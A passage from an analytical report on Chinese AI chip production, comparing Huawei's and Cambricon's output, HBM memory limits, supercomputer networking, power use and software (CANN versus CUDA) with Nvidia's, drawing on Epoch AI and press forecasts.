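Huawei's share of China's AI computing power may be lower than 80%. TrendForce forecasts that Chinese suppliers will take 79% of the market, including 23 percentage points for chips that internet companies design for themselves. That would leave Huawei with at most 71% of the Chinese suppliers' total, though TrendForce may not be measuring computing power. If Huawei made only half of China's computing power, the national total would be about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 8% of Nvidia's.

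Cambricon, the most ambitious of the other chipmakers, aims to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output. Up to 300,000 of these would be its advanced Siyuan 590 and 690 chips. ByteDance accounts for more than half of its orders. Tom's Hardware reports a yield of about 20% on Cambricon's largest dies and warns that finished dies could go unused for lack of HBM.

Cambricon's Siyuan 690 has about 196 gigabytes of HBM3 and performs more than 0.7 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, according to brokerage research quoted in 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*, a Chinese news report. On Epoch AI's assumptions, Chinese production would leave only about 7 million gigabytes of HBM in 2026 for all designers other than Huawei, enough for about 35,000 of these chips. Cambricon therefore has to rely mostly on foreign memory, make cheaper chips with less memory, or fall far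 short of its target.

But if Cambricon did make 300,000 chips as fast as the 690, they would supply about 210,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figure of 80% for Huawei's share leaves only 220,000 for all of Huawei's Chinese rivals combined. Those rivals also include Baidu, Alibaba and Hygon, and a smaller firm, Iluvatar CoreX, expects to supply 100,000 chips to ByteDance alone. So either Cambricon will fall short or Huawei's share is below 80%.

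Comparing China with Nvidia alone also makes China's relative position look stronger than it is. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia takes about 52% of the world's HBM in 2026, and most of the rest goes to other foreign designers, such as AMD and Google.

Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) attributes price increases at Huawei and Cambricon to soaring HBM costs. Huawei's 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000 in September, and its 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000. Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,500) for the 950DT, close to the $40,000 that Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's far more powerful B300.

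### If Huawei had only Chinese HBM

Epoch AI also models a narrower case, in which Huawei makes only chips with HBM from CXMT and XMC. In 2026 those would be the 240,000 950DTs, and Nvidia would make nearly 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 Huawei would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia. On this basis, Epoch AI says Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

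The 1% figure understates what Huawei could make if all foreign memory supplies stopped, because it leaves out the 950PR, whose memory CXMT can probably supply. With the 950PR included, Huawei would make 990,000 chips in 2026 without foreign memory, equivalent to about 500,000 H100s or 2.2% of Nvidia's output. However, about three-quarters of those chips would be 950PRs, which are not suited to decode or training.

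Epoch AI's model assumes that CXMT reaches its 2026 rate of 30,000 HBM wafers a month only in December, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. These assumptions cut the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. They seem reasonable, given how little HBM CXMT was making in the autumn. They also matter less each year, since capacity that arrives too late for 2026 still counts in 2027.

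Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it. Smuggling could raise Huawei's output, but not enough to catch up with Nvidia. If in 2028 Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers could supply to it, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. That much HBM would cost more than $40 billion even at $15 a gigabyte, and Epoch AI calls the scenario implausible.

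### From a memory limit to a performance limit

Epoch AI splits Nvidia's lead in the Chinese-HBM case into the amount of usable memory each company has and what it gets from each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| **Total computing power** | **about 200 times** | **about 100 times** |
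| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| **Total memory bandwidth** | **71 times** | **32 times** |

In 2026 Huawei is far behind Nvidia in total computing power, mostly because it has so little high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By 2028 the Chinese memory makers CXMT and XMC should have much more capacity and better yields, closing most of the gap in memory. But by then Nvidia will be selling mainly Rubin Ultra, which does far more computation per gigabyte of memory, so the gap in total computing power will only halve. Better chips would then help Huawei more than extra memory.

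Huawei comes closer to Nvidia when output is measured by the combined memory bandwidth of all chips, which is probably the better measure for decode. Memory speed has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed across the industry, so a lag of three or four years leaves Huawei less far behind in bandwidth. In the Chinese-HBM case, Huawei reaches 1.4% of Nvidia's total bandwidth in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Its full 2026 output, including the 950PR and the chips with foreign memory, has 5% to 6% of Nvidia's total.

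The 2028 figures depend on Rubin Ultra, a chip that Nvidia has not finished. Epoch AI assumes it will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to 1 terabyte. With 1 terabyte, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte would shrink from 9 times to a little over 2 times. Nvidia would also need four times as much HBM for each chip, so it would make fewer chips.

Huawei's decision to bring the Ascend 960DT forward may not increase the total computing power it produces while the supply of HBM limits production. A 960DT has 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the 96-gigabyte 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to sell in 2026, but only twice the 8-bit speed. The same supply of HBM would therefore provide a third less computing power if it went into 960DTs. Customers may still prefer the 960DT, because it reads its memory more than twice as fast and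 a large model fits on fewer chips.

Huawei could put less memory on each chip, as Nvidia may do with Rubin Ultra. It would then use more logic silicon per gigabyte of memory, and SMIC's wafer output could become the limit again.

### What 2030 might look like

Chinese memory makers plan to keep expanding after 2028. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030, and some estimates put total Chinese capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of that year. Epoch AI tests a more optimistic case of 2 million wafers a month, with 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times the HBM capacity of late 2026.

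Huawei would then make roughly 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. With 1.4 million wafers instead of 2 million, it would make 8 to 13 million. This comparison favors Huawei because it sets Huawei's 2030 output against Nvidia's 2028 output. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to double each year between 2026 and 2028. If that continued, Nvidia would make about 400 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and Huawei's output would be 3% to 5% of Nvidia's.

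Epoch AI assumed that Huawei would by then be selling a chip with 384 gigabytes of memory that performs 16 quadrillion FP4 operations per second, which implies about 8 quadrillion at FP8. Huawei has since announced that the Ascend 980 will have 384 gigabytes and perform 7.2 quadrillion FP8 operations per second, which lowers the estimate by only about a tenth.

However, SMIC would have to make enough logic dies to keep up. An Ascend 980 would need roughly 4,000 square millimetres of logic silicon if its speed grows in line with its transistor count and SMIC reaches the density projected for its N+5 process. At the yields estimated for the 950's dies, the 3 to 4.5 million chips in Epoch AI's scenario would take very roughly 50,000 to 75,000 wafers a month. SMIC's total advanced capacity in 2026 is 60,000 wafers a month on the highest estimate. Tom's Hardware reports a target of 500,000 by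 2030, which would be more than enough, but SMIC is very far from reaching it.

### Why other forecasts differ

Forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output differ mostly because they make different assumptions about memory. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, from September 2025, reported the earliest detailed plan. Its figure of 1.6 million dies equals about 800,000 chips, since the 910C and the 950 each use two logic dies.

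| Source | Forecast for 2026 | What drives the number |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, September 2025 | up to 1.6 million dies, including 600,000 910Cs | Huawei's plans before the 950 went on sale |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | under 1 million chips; 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM only | every chip needs HBM, and the foreign stock runs out |
| JP Morgan, 2025 | dies for 700,000 to 740,000 Ascend 950s | factory output of logic dies |
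| Wall Street Journal, cited by Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips | Huawei's own expectation |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million chips | all memory sources, including non-HBM |

Patel and colleagues' estimate for Chinese HBM, 250,000 to 300,000 chips, is close to Epoch AI's 240,000. Almost all the difference between their totals comes from the 750,000 950PRs and from foreign HBM that lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected. Epoch AI's agreement with the Wall Street Journal is weaker support than it appears, because half of Epoch AI's total is a reported Huawei target.

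Huawei's revenue forecast suggests that 1.5 million chips may be too high. The company expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, based on orders received by the spring. At prices from the start of the year, 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in about $12.5 billion, close to the forecast. But 320,000 950DTs at more than $37,000 each would add another $12 billion. Either the forecast left out the 950DT, which was not yet on sale, or Huawei expects to deliver far fewer of them in 2026.

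Banks tend to forecast the market's value in dollars, which is a poor guide to computing power because prices change so much. Morgan Stanley estimates that the Chinese AI chip market could reach $67 billion by 2030. A 950PR at 80,000 yuan costs about $24,000 per H100-equivalent. For Epoch AI's 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents to fit within $67 billion, that price would have to fall to $5,600 or less, even if Huawei made every sale. A fall of that size is plausible, since the Ascend 980 should be about seven times as fast as the 950PR at FP8.

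The lowest forecast came from Kessler of the US Commerce Department, who told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues rejected that figure as far too low. They and Epoch AI both put the 2025 total at about 800,000. Kessler probably underestimated SMIC's output, left out the dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC, or both.

### Older forecasts against what happened

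Nobody outside Huawei has published an audited count of its chips, so the only check on older forecasts is newer estimates. Patel and colleagues were right that memory would become the main limit and, though only just, that CXMT would probably produce HBM3E in 2026. They were wrong that Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025, because they did not expect it to sell hundreds of thousands of accelerators without HBM. They also underestimated CXMT's ordinary memory business. In 2025 they expected CXMT to reach 490,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2030, but Wang and colleagues now expect 500,000 by the end of 2028.

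*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, assumed that in mid-2026 China's domestic chips would be about three years behind the best American designs made in Taiwan. That was slightly too favourable to China, since Epoch AI finds that the Ascend 950DT lags by about four years.

The other assumption was that China would have about 12% of the world's AI computing power, from smuggled chips, older imports and its own production. That figure covers all the chips in use, so one year's output cannot disprove it. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues put the American share at more than 70%, which is consistent with 12% in China. But China's new supply in 2026 is well below 12% of the world's. Domestic designers will add about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and licensed H200s will add between 0.1 and 0.6 million, depending on how many of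 the H200s in Hong Kong are counted. Together that is at most about 7% of the combined output of Nvidia and the Chinese designers, and a smaller share of the world's output. If China did have 12% at the start of the year, its share has probably been falling, unless smuggled chips or the weaker Nvidia cards that Chinese companies have ordered make up a large part of the difference.

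## Supercomputers built from domestic chips

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which went on sale in 2025, does more arithmetic than Nvidia's 72-chip rack, but it uses five times as many chips and far more electricity. Huawei also announced much larger systems for 2026 and 2027, but those launched so far seem to have about a quarter of the promised chips or fewer.

### How weak chips can stand in for strong ones

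Developers spread a large model over many chips in several ways at once, and some of these ways need much more communication than others. Liao Heng is chief scientist of HiSilicon, Huawei's chip division. Liao (2026), in *Many Processors, Still One Computer*, ranks the methods by how often the chips have to exchange results. These are four of them:

| Method | What each chip holds | How often chips exchange data | Distance the method tolerates |
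|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | part of a single matrix multiplication | many times per layer of the model | very short |
| Expert parallelism | some of the model's "experts", specialised parts that each handle a few tokens | in bursts, between all the chips in the group | short |
| Pipeline parallelism | a few successive layers | when one stage hands over to the next | from rack to rack |
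| Data parallelism | a copy of the model, with its own share of the training data | once per training step | from hall to hall |

In each round, the chips compute, exchange results and wait for one another before starting the next. A round therefore takes the slowest chip's computing time, plus the amount of data sent divided by the network speed, plus the time needed to synchronise.

Cutting the work into smaller pieces changes the balance between arithmetic and communication. If an engineer halves the edge of a block in a matrix multiplication, the block needs an eighth of the arithmetic but still a quarter of the data. Eight small blocks therefore move twice as much data in total as the large one. Suppose a strong chip spends 80 milliseconds on arithmetic and 10 on exchanging data, and eight chips with an eighth of its speed take over the job:

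| Set-up | Arithmetic (ms) | Exchange (ms) | Total (ms) | Share of time spent on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strong chip | 80 | 10 | 90 | 89% |
| Eight weak chips, each with links as fast as the strong chip's | 80 | 2.5 | 82.5 | 97% |
| Eight weak chips with links an eighth as fast | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80% |
| Eight weak chips with fast links that deliver a tenth of their speed | 80 | 25 | 105 | 76% |

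Several weak chips can replace a strong one quite well if the links between them stay fast. On paper, Huawei's links are fast. Its 950DT has about 7.5 times as much link speed per unit of FP4 arithmetic as Nvidia's B300.

Whether a 950DT system is closer to the second row or the last depends on how much of that speed it keeps over long distances. Some jobs also don't divide well, such as Liao's example of a search through a large irregular network, where every part needs a little data from every other part. He recommends keeping such jobs inside one tightly linked system.

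### Full-speed and layered networks

In a non-blocking network, every chip can send data to any other chip at its top rate, even when all the chips send at once. Nvidia's 72-chip rack works this way. According to Epoch AI, each Blackwell chip can send 0.9 terabytes per second inside the rack but only about 0.1 terabytes per second to chips outside it. Nvidia's software therefore keeps the heaviest traffic inside one rack where possible.

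CloudMatrix 384 has a full-speed network too. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, most of whom work at Huawei, describe how it connects 48 servers with eight accelerators each:

1. Each server contains seven switch chips, which direct traffic between the accelerators.
2. Each of these seven has 16 links, which lead to 16 larger switches in separate racks.
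3. Each of the larger switches has 48 ports, one for every server.

Data moves between servers in Huawei's 48-server system less than 3% slower than within a server, with less than a microsecond of added delay. Four of the system's 16 racks contain only switches. The 48 servers already use all 48 ports, so a larger system would need switches with more ports or another layer of switches. Each extra layer adds expense, electricity use and delay.

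Huawei connected 8,192 chips through a layered network, giving up full speed between distant chips. Epoch AI describes 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods joined by more switches. Neighbouring chips have the shortest and fastest connections, while distant chips communicate over links that other chips may also be using. A chip can send data into the network at the advertised 1 terabyte per second, but a distant chip may receive much less.

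If each of 8,192 chips sent equal amounts of data to all the others, seven-eighths of the traffic on Huawei's system would leave the sender's pod. On the same number of Blackwell chips, 99% would leave the sender's rack and slow to 0.1 terabytes per second. Huawei's network would be faster for this kind of traffic if its upper layers delivered more than a tenth of the advertised speed, a modest requirement. But Huawei does not publish the figures needed to check this, such as the speed at which one half of the system can send data to the other half.

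Layered networks can work well. Google links 9,216 of its own accelerators in a grid-like network where speed also depends on position, but its engineers write the software and have years of experience placing work on that grid. Huawei's customers mostly write their own programs and have less experience with the layout of Huawei's network.

Expert parallelism is probably the workload that best suits Huawei's design. With more chips, each one holds fewer experts and so needs less computing power and memory. Huawei says 96% of the messages are only two bytes long, so the number of messages a chip can handle matters more than the width of its links.

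### Huawei's systems beside Nvidia's

The figures in the table below are the chips' specifications multiplied by the number of chips, except for CloudMatrix's computing speed, which is Huawei's own figure. Speeds are for FP4 arithmetic, except for CloudMatrix, whose 910C chips have no FP4 circuits. An exaflop is a quintillion operations per second, and a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes.

| System | Chips | Arithmetic (exaflops) | Memory bandwidth (PB/s) | Network | Date |
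|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.3 (16-bit) | 1.2 | full speed | 2025 |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 16 | 33 | layered | late 2026 (plan) |
| Atlas 960E SuperPoD | 4,096 | 16 | 39 | not stated | 2027 (plan) |
| Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 62 | 149 | layered | late 2027 (plan) |
| Nvidia Blackwell rack (B300) | 72 | 1.0 | 0.6 | full speed | 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin rack | 72 | 2.5 | 1.6 | full speed | late 2026 |

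A full Atlas 950 SuperPoD would do 17 times as much FP4 arithmetic as an Nvidia Blackwell rack, but with 114 times as many chips. In 8-bit arithmetic, it would match about 4,100 H100s. Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods* says the SuperPoD fills 128 racks and 1,000 square metres. At 64 chips per rack, the chips alone would fill all 128 racks, so the switches probably need more. Counting only the 128 chip racks, each would do about an eighth as much FP4 arithmetic as a Blackwell rack.

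Comparing one SuperPoD with one Nvidia rack is also misleading, because Nvidia's customers link hundreds of racks. Seventeen Blackwell racks match the SuperPoD's FP4 arithmetic, and 57 match its memory bandwidth. The SuperPoD's chips would cost about $307 million at 250,000 yuan per 950DT, the price Huawei was quoting this autumn. At $40,000 each, the B300 chips in the Nvidia racks would cost about $49 million for equal arithmetic or $164 million for equal bandwidth, but Chinese companies cannot legally buy them.

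Nvidia is also increasing the number of chips it connects at full speed. Epoch AI expects a system of 576 Rubin Ultra chips in 2028, with copper links inside each rack and optical links between racks. The next generation, Feynman, could raise the number to 1,152. Nvidia could build a layered system of thousands of chips, but it has less reason to accept the drawbacks because much of its customers' heavy traffic already stays within a group of 72 powerful chips.

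### Smaller systems than Huawei announced

In September 2025 Huawei (2025) announced SuperPoDs of 8,192 and 15,488 chips and called them the most powerful in the world. A year later it launched the Atlas 960E with 4,096 chips. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes this as an increase from a maximum of 1,024 chips in the previous generation. That earlier maximum is one pod of the design that Epoch AI describes, and an eighth of the size of the smaller SuperPoD Huawei had announced.

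Huawei may still build the larger versions. On the day of the launch, Jin (2026) reported a 15,488-chip system with 220 racks and an area of about 2,200 square metres in *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD*. But a customer who wants a large Huawei system today probably gets 384 or 1,024 chips in one fast group. Huawei's choice seems reasonable, since the network is weakest in its upper layers.

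Huawei has also been vague about whether the new systems are on sale. *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026), an account of the keynote at Huawei's September conference, says that Ascend 950 supernodes were already in commercial use at scale. On the same day, Xu told foreign journalists that systems with the 950DT were still in testing and that large-scale supply would begin at the end of the year or early in 2027, according to a summary by Huawei (2026). Both statements can be true if the systems already in use contain the 950PR, but neither source says so.

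Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 of its older supernodes, which use the 910C. If all of them were full-size, they would contain 384,000 chips, equal to about 300,000 H100s.

### Failures and electricity

Large systems break down more often simply because they have more parts. Suppose each chip, together with its links, fails once in five years on average:

| Chips in the system | Average time between failures |
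|---|---|
| 72 | 25 days |
| 384 | 5 days |
| 8,192 | 5 hours |
| 256,000 | 10 minutes |

During training, a single failure can stop all the chips, because each waits for the others. Engineers periodically save copies of the model and restart from the latest one, but a job that fails every ten minutes would make little progress this way. A large cluster therefore has to keep running when a part breaks. Liao recommends giving each chip many outgoing links, so that another path remains if one breaks, and keeping most synchronisation inside small groups, so that a fault delays one group instead of the whole machine.

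Assembly is another risk. Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-chip Blackwell racks, and Epoch AI thinks people underestimate the difficulty of building a system a hundred times larger.

The links also use a lot of electricity. Liao says more than 80% of the energy in large clusters goes into moving data, but he cites Huawei's own website for its networking protocol, UnifiedBus, so the figure needs independent support. Copper cables are cheap but only work over short distances at high speeds, so large systems need optical links with parts that convert electrical signals into light.

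The Atlas 960E puts these converters right beside the chips, an arrangement called near-packaged optics. According to Huawei (2026), 5,500 of the new converters replace 48,000 conventional optical modules and reduce power use by more than 550 kilowatts. That is about 134 watts for each of the 4,096 chips, a large saving when each chip draws several hundred watts. Huawei also says the change doubles the time between faults and makes the system available 99.8% of the time, which allows about 17 hours of downtime a year. These are the manufacturer's figures, and customers have hardly used the product yet.

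The best power figure for CloudMatrix 384 is an estimate by SemiAnalysis, which in April 2025 put the whole system at about 559 kilowatts, compared with about 145 for Nvidia's Blackwell rack. CloudMatrix does about 1.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second, so it uses roughly 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of arithmetic. The system total comes to about 1.5 kilowatts per Ascend chip, including its share of the processors, switches and optical parts.

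### What engineers have measured

The best published tests of CloudMatrix measure how fast it runs DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Zuo and colleagues tested it with prompts of about 4,000 tokens and compared their results with DeepSeek's figures for its own service, which ran on Nvidia's H800. Speeds are in tokens per second per chip:

| Task | Ascend 910C in CloudMatrix | Nvidia H800 at DeepSeek |
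|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | 6,688 | 4,026 |
| Writing answers, up to 50 milliseconds per token | 1,943 | 1,850 |
| Writing answers, up to 15 milliseconds per token | 538 | – |

The 910C was slightly faster than the H800 at generating answers, although it does only about three-quarters as much 8-bit arithmetic. This looks much better than DeepSeek's earlier finding that the 910C ran models at 60% of the H100's speed. Better software probably explains part of the difference, since Huawei's engineers rewrote many of the basic operations for this one model. But the comparison with the H800 also favours Huawei, because its engineers ran a controlled test with prompts of one length, whereas DeepSeek reported averages from a live service handling whatever users sent.

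A second study, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), reported 2,400 tokens per second per chip within the same 50-millisecond limit, on a system of 144 chips. Sending tokens to the experts and collecting the results took about 36% of the total time, even on Huawei's full-speed network. The paper presents this as efficient, and it may be for a model spread across so many chips.

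The results also depend heavily on how quickly each user wants an answer. When Zuo and colleagues cut the time limit from 50 to 15 milliseconds per token, output per chip fell by 72%, because each chip could serve fewer users at once.

For training, Huawei has published claims and simulations. The usual measure is utilisation, the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that actually goes into the model. Huawei says that communication takes more than 40% of the training time in a cluster of 100,000 chips built from ordinary eight-chip servers. Two numbers from the same conference describe how much supernodes help:

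- 李 quotes a Huawei executive who said that utilisation in a cluster of 100,000 chips rises from 20% to 35%, which is 1.75 times as much.
- 杨 reports a simulation by a Huawei laboratory in which utilisation rose 2.75 times when 4,096-chip supernodes replaced eight-chip servers. From a starting point of 20%, that would give 55%.

The two claims may use different starting points. The lower one is more believable, and it would still be a large gain, since 100,000 chips at 35% do as much useful work as 175,000 at 20%.

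### The DeepSeek cluster and the year's supply

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to unnamed people quoted in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Together they would match about 80,000 Nvidia H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. The chips would cost about $6 billion at Huawei's quoted price, though a buyer of that size would probably pay less.

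Huawei will struggle to deliver them soon, because the order equals half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026. 快科技's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026) also puts 2026 production at several hundred thousand chips and reports that the order may take more than a year to fill. If Chinese memory makers have supplied as little HBM as the autumn reports suggest, the order could exceed Huawei's entire 2026 output.

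Huawei says it is deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 chips, about half the size of the 500,000-chip "SuperCluster" it had planned for the end of 2026. If those chips are 950DTs, this cluster and DeepSeek's together need 416,000 of them, well above Epoch AI's estimate for the year. Liao told journalists that clusters of this size are for training, and that six or seven Chinese laboratories will want to train models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years. Supplying each of them with 256,000 chips would take Huawei roughly five years at its 2026 production rate. Xu said the amount of training that moves to Ascend depends more on how many chips Huawei can supply than on persuading developers.

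The DeepSeek cluster's arithmetic speed would be modest by American standards. The AI company xAI had about 200,000 Nvidia accelerators at its Memphis site by mid-2025, all at least as fast as an H100, and the largest American sites have grown since. At FP4 precision, 160,000 950DTs match about 24,000 B300s, or 330 Blackwell racks.

However, DeepSeek wants the cluster for running models, where memory bandwidth matters more. The cluster has as much memory bandwidth as 80,000 B300s, which would be a very large installation anywhere. CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) reports that a shortage of computing power limits how many requests DeepSeek's best model can serve. DeepSeek expects to cut its price sharply once the Ascend 950 systems arrive in large numbers.

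DeepSeek designed the site for about a gigawatt, and 160,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each would draw less than a quarter of that, so the site is not the obstacle. The 1.5 kilowatts is the estimate for CloudMatrix, so the actual draw per chip could be somewhat different.

### National targets and western data centres

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wants China to have 9,800 exaflops of "intelligent computing" capacity by 2030, according to Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*. Hart attributes the target to a five-year plan that the ministry announced on 7 September 2026. He gives no number format, which changes the meaning of the target a great deal:

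| If the target counts | Number of H100s | Number of Ascend 950DTs |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations | 9.9 million | 17.8 million |
| 8-bit operations | 5.0 million | 9.8 million |
| 4-bit operations, all on Ascend 950s | 2.5 million | 4.9 million |

Even the most demanding version of the target is less than half of Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 alone. Chinese designers' output is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents this year and would have to rise a lot to fill the gap by itself, but the target covers all the capacity in the country, including Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already own. If Epoch AI's most optimistic forecast for Chinese memory came true, Huawei could make enough chips in 2030 alone to meet the target in any of the three formats.

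Hart also reports planned investment of about $532 billion over the five years, for information infrastructure in general rather than AI chips specifically.

The government has been steering data centres to the west and north of the country since 2022 under a programme called "East Data, West Computing". Most users live in the east, but land and electricity are cheaper in provinces such as Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Guizhou. The distance matters little for AI. Training does not involve users, and a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre, which is less than a model takes to write one word.

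China generates about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than twice as much as the United States. Meeting the whole 2030 target with Ascend 950s, at 1.5 kilowatts each, would take about 15 gigawatts if the target counts 8-bit operations and 27 if it counts 16-bit ones. That is roughly 1% to 2% of China's current generation, so the country as a whole, at least, can power large numbers of inefficient chips.

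A single site is more constrained, because all of its power must come through one part of the grid. Liao gave this as one reason for the size of Huawei's largest cluster and called 200,000 chips a fairly conservative number for one campus. Removing heat also takes space. He estimates in his paper that a hall drawing a gigawatt might hold only a thousand racks and still cover a square kilometre. This is why Huawei prefers to spread its racks out and connect them with optical links, while Nvidia packs its racks tightly.

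Exaflops are also a poor measure of useful capacity because they count idle machines. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. Local governments and inexperienced investors had built many centres quickly in 2023 and 2024, often with chips or networks unsuitable for training large models. Yet by 2026 DeepSeek was short of computing power and Huawei could not meet demand in China. Shortages and idle capacity can coexist because a developer that needs 10,000 well-connected chips gains little from 100 scattered centres with 100 chips each. A national target that counts both in the same way gives local officials little reason to build large, well-connected clusters.

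### CANN and CUDA

Both Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN sit between the chip and PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers write their models. Zuo and colleagues describe three layers in CANN and compare them with CUDA's:

- The driver lets the operating system control the chip and assigns its memory.
- The runtime starts programs and decides which operations run when.
- The libraries contain ready-made, carefully tuned versions of common operations, such as matrix multiplication and the exchange of data between chips.

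CANN also has a graph engine, which processes a whole model at once and merges steps to save time. A researcher who uses only common operations can move a PyTorch program from Nvidia to Ascend by installing an adapter and making a few changes. If a developer invents a new operation, someone has to write and tune it for the Ascend chip, often with fewer examples and worse tools than CUDA offers. CANN first appeared in 2018, about a decade after CUDA.

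According to Epoch AI, earlier Ascend chips made this harder because they ran code in a style called SIMD, in which the programmer handles fixed groups of numbers directly. SIMD is efficient, but it is difficult to write and incompatible with software for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's CUDA uses a style called SIMT, in which the programmer writes instructions for one thread and the chip runs thousands of threads at once. The Ascend 950 supports both. Huawei used scarce silicon to add SIMT even though it was making the chip's dies smaller, so it evidently regards software as a serious weakness.

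Newer programming languages could also reduce CUDA's advantage. Triton, from OpenAI, and TileLang, from Peking University, let a developer describe an operation on blocks of data and leave much of the chip-specific work to a compiler. Liao says DeepSeek has adopted TileLang as one of its main ways of writing code. An operation written this way should be easier to move between Nvidia and Ascend chips, though each chip still needs a good compiler.

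Huawei (2026) says that all components of CANN are now open source, and PyTorch's official website offers Ascend as a platform that users can install directly. By Huawei's count, 5,200 developers are active in the CANN community each month, and 61% of developers now come from outside the company. Previously, Huawei's own staff did most of the maintenance. The CANN community is still small next to CUDA's, for which Nvidia claims millions of developers, although the two counts do not measure the same thing.

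Epoch AI puts Huawei's CANN software years behind Nvidia's CUDA but thinks it could plausibly become competitive. Nvidia's software improved largely because leading AI companies kept running into its limits and reporting them. Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei, and they may share more detail about their models, since many of them already publish their work.

### Models trained on Ascend, and models that only run on it

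Running a finished model on a new chip is much easier than training one on it. A company that runs models can divide its users among many small groups of chips, so a fault in one group leaves the others working. Training needs thousands of chips to work in step for weeks, with few interruptions and no buildup of small numerical errors. China built a leading scientific supercomputer, Sunway TaihuLight, from its own processors in 2016, but experience with scientific programs doesn't carry over easily to training AI models.

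DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips in 2025. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The Financial Times reported the failure that August, quoting industry insiders who blamed unstable chips, slow links between them and poor software. The chips' lack of FP8 circuits may also have contributed, because DeepSeek's models use that number format to save computing power. Ascend chips of that time could handle 8-bit whole numbers, which are good enough for running models but less suitable for training.

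Other developers have succeeded, mostly with less demanding models or with a lot of help from Huawei:

| Model | Developer | Trained on | Runs on Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (718 billion parameters) | Huawei | Ascend | yes |
| GLM-Image | Zhipu AI | Ascend | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 (671 billion parameters) | DeepSeek | Nvidia H800 | yes |
| DeepSeek R2 | DeepSeek | failed on Ascend, then Nvidia | – |

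Pangu Ultra MoE is the most impressive of these for Huawei because it is larger than DeepSeek's R1 and has a similar design. It shows that an Ascend cluster can train a big modern model from start to finish when Huawei runs the cluster. Doing the same at the scale of today's best models would be a harder test for an outside laboratory, and DeepSeek's R2 is the best-known attempt.

Huawei says that developers have trained more than 40 models from scratch on Ascend. The count means little without the models' sizes and quality, since a small speech-recognition model would count as much as Pangu. Hart writes that DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, showed that developers could match the best models without American chips. He does not separate training V4 from running it, so his claim is weak evidence that DeepSeek has solved its training problem.

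Huawei's chips and software have improved since the failed run. The 950DT has FP8 circuits and 2.5 times the link speed of the 910C, and it supports CUDA-style programming. CANN is open, and more outside engineers work on it. Chinese developers also have a stronger reason to put up with CANN's faults now that Washington and Beijing have limited their access to Nvidia's chips. Xu called the 950DT's results in training tests "pretty good" and expects many developers to train on it from 2027.

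He is selling the product, though, and at least one big customer is more cautious. 快科技 reports that DeepSeek, which probably knows the Ascend line as well as any company outside Huawei, does not currently plan to train models on any of the 950DTs it is ordering.

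## What the Chinese state does to replace foreign chips

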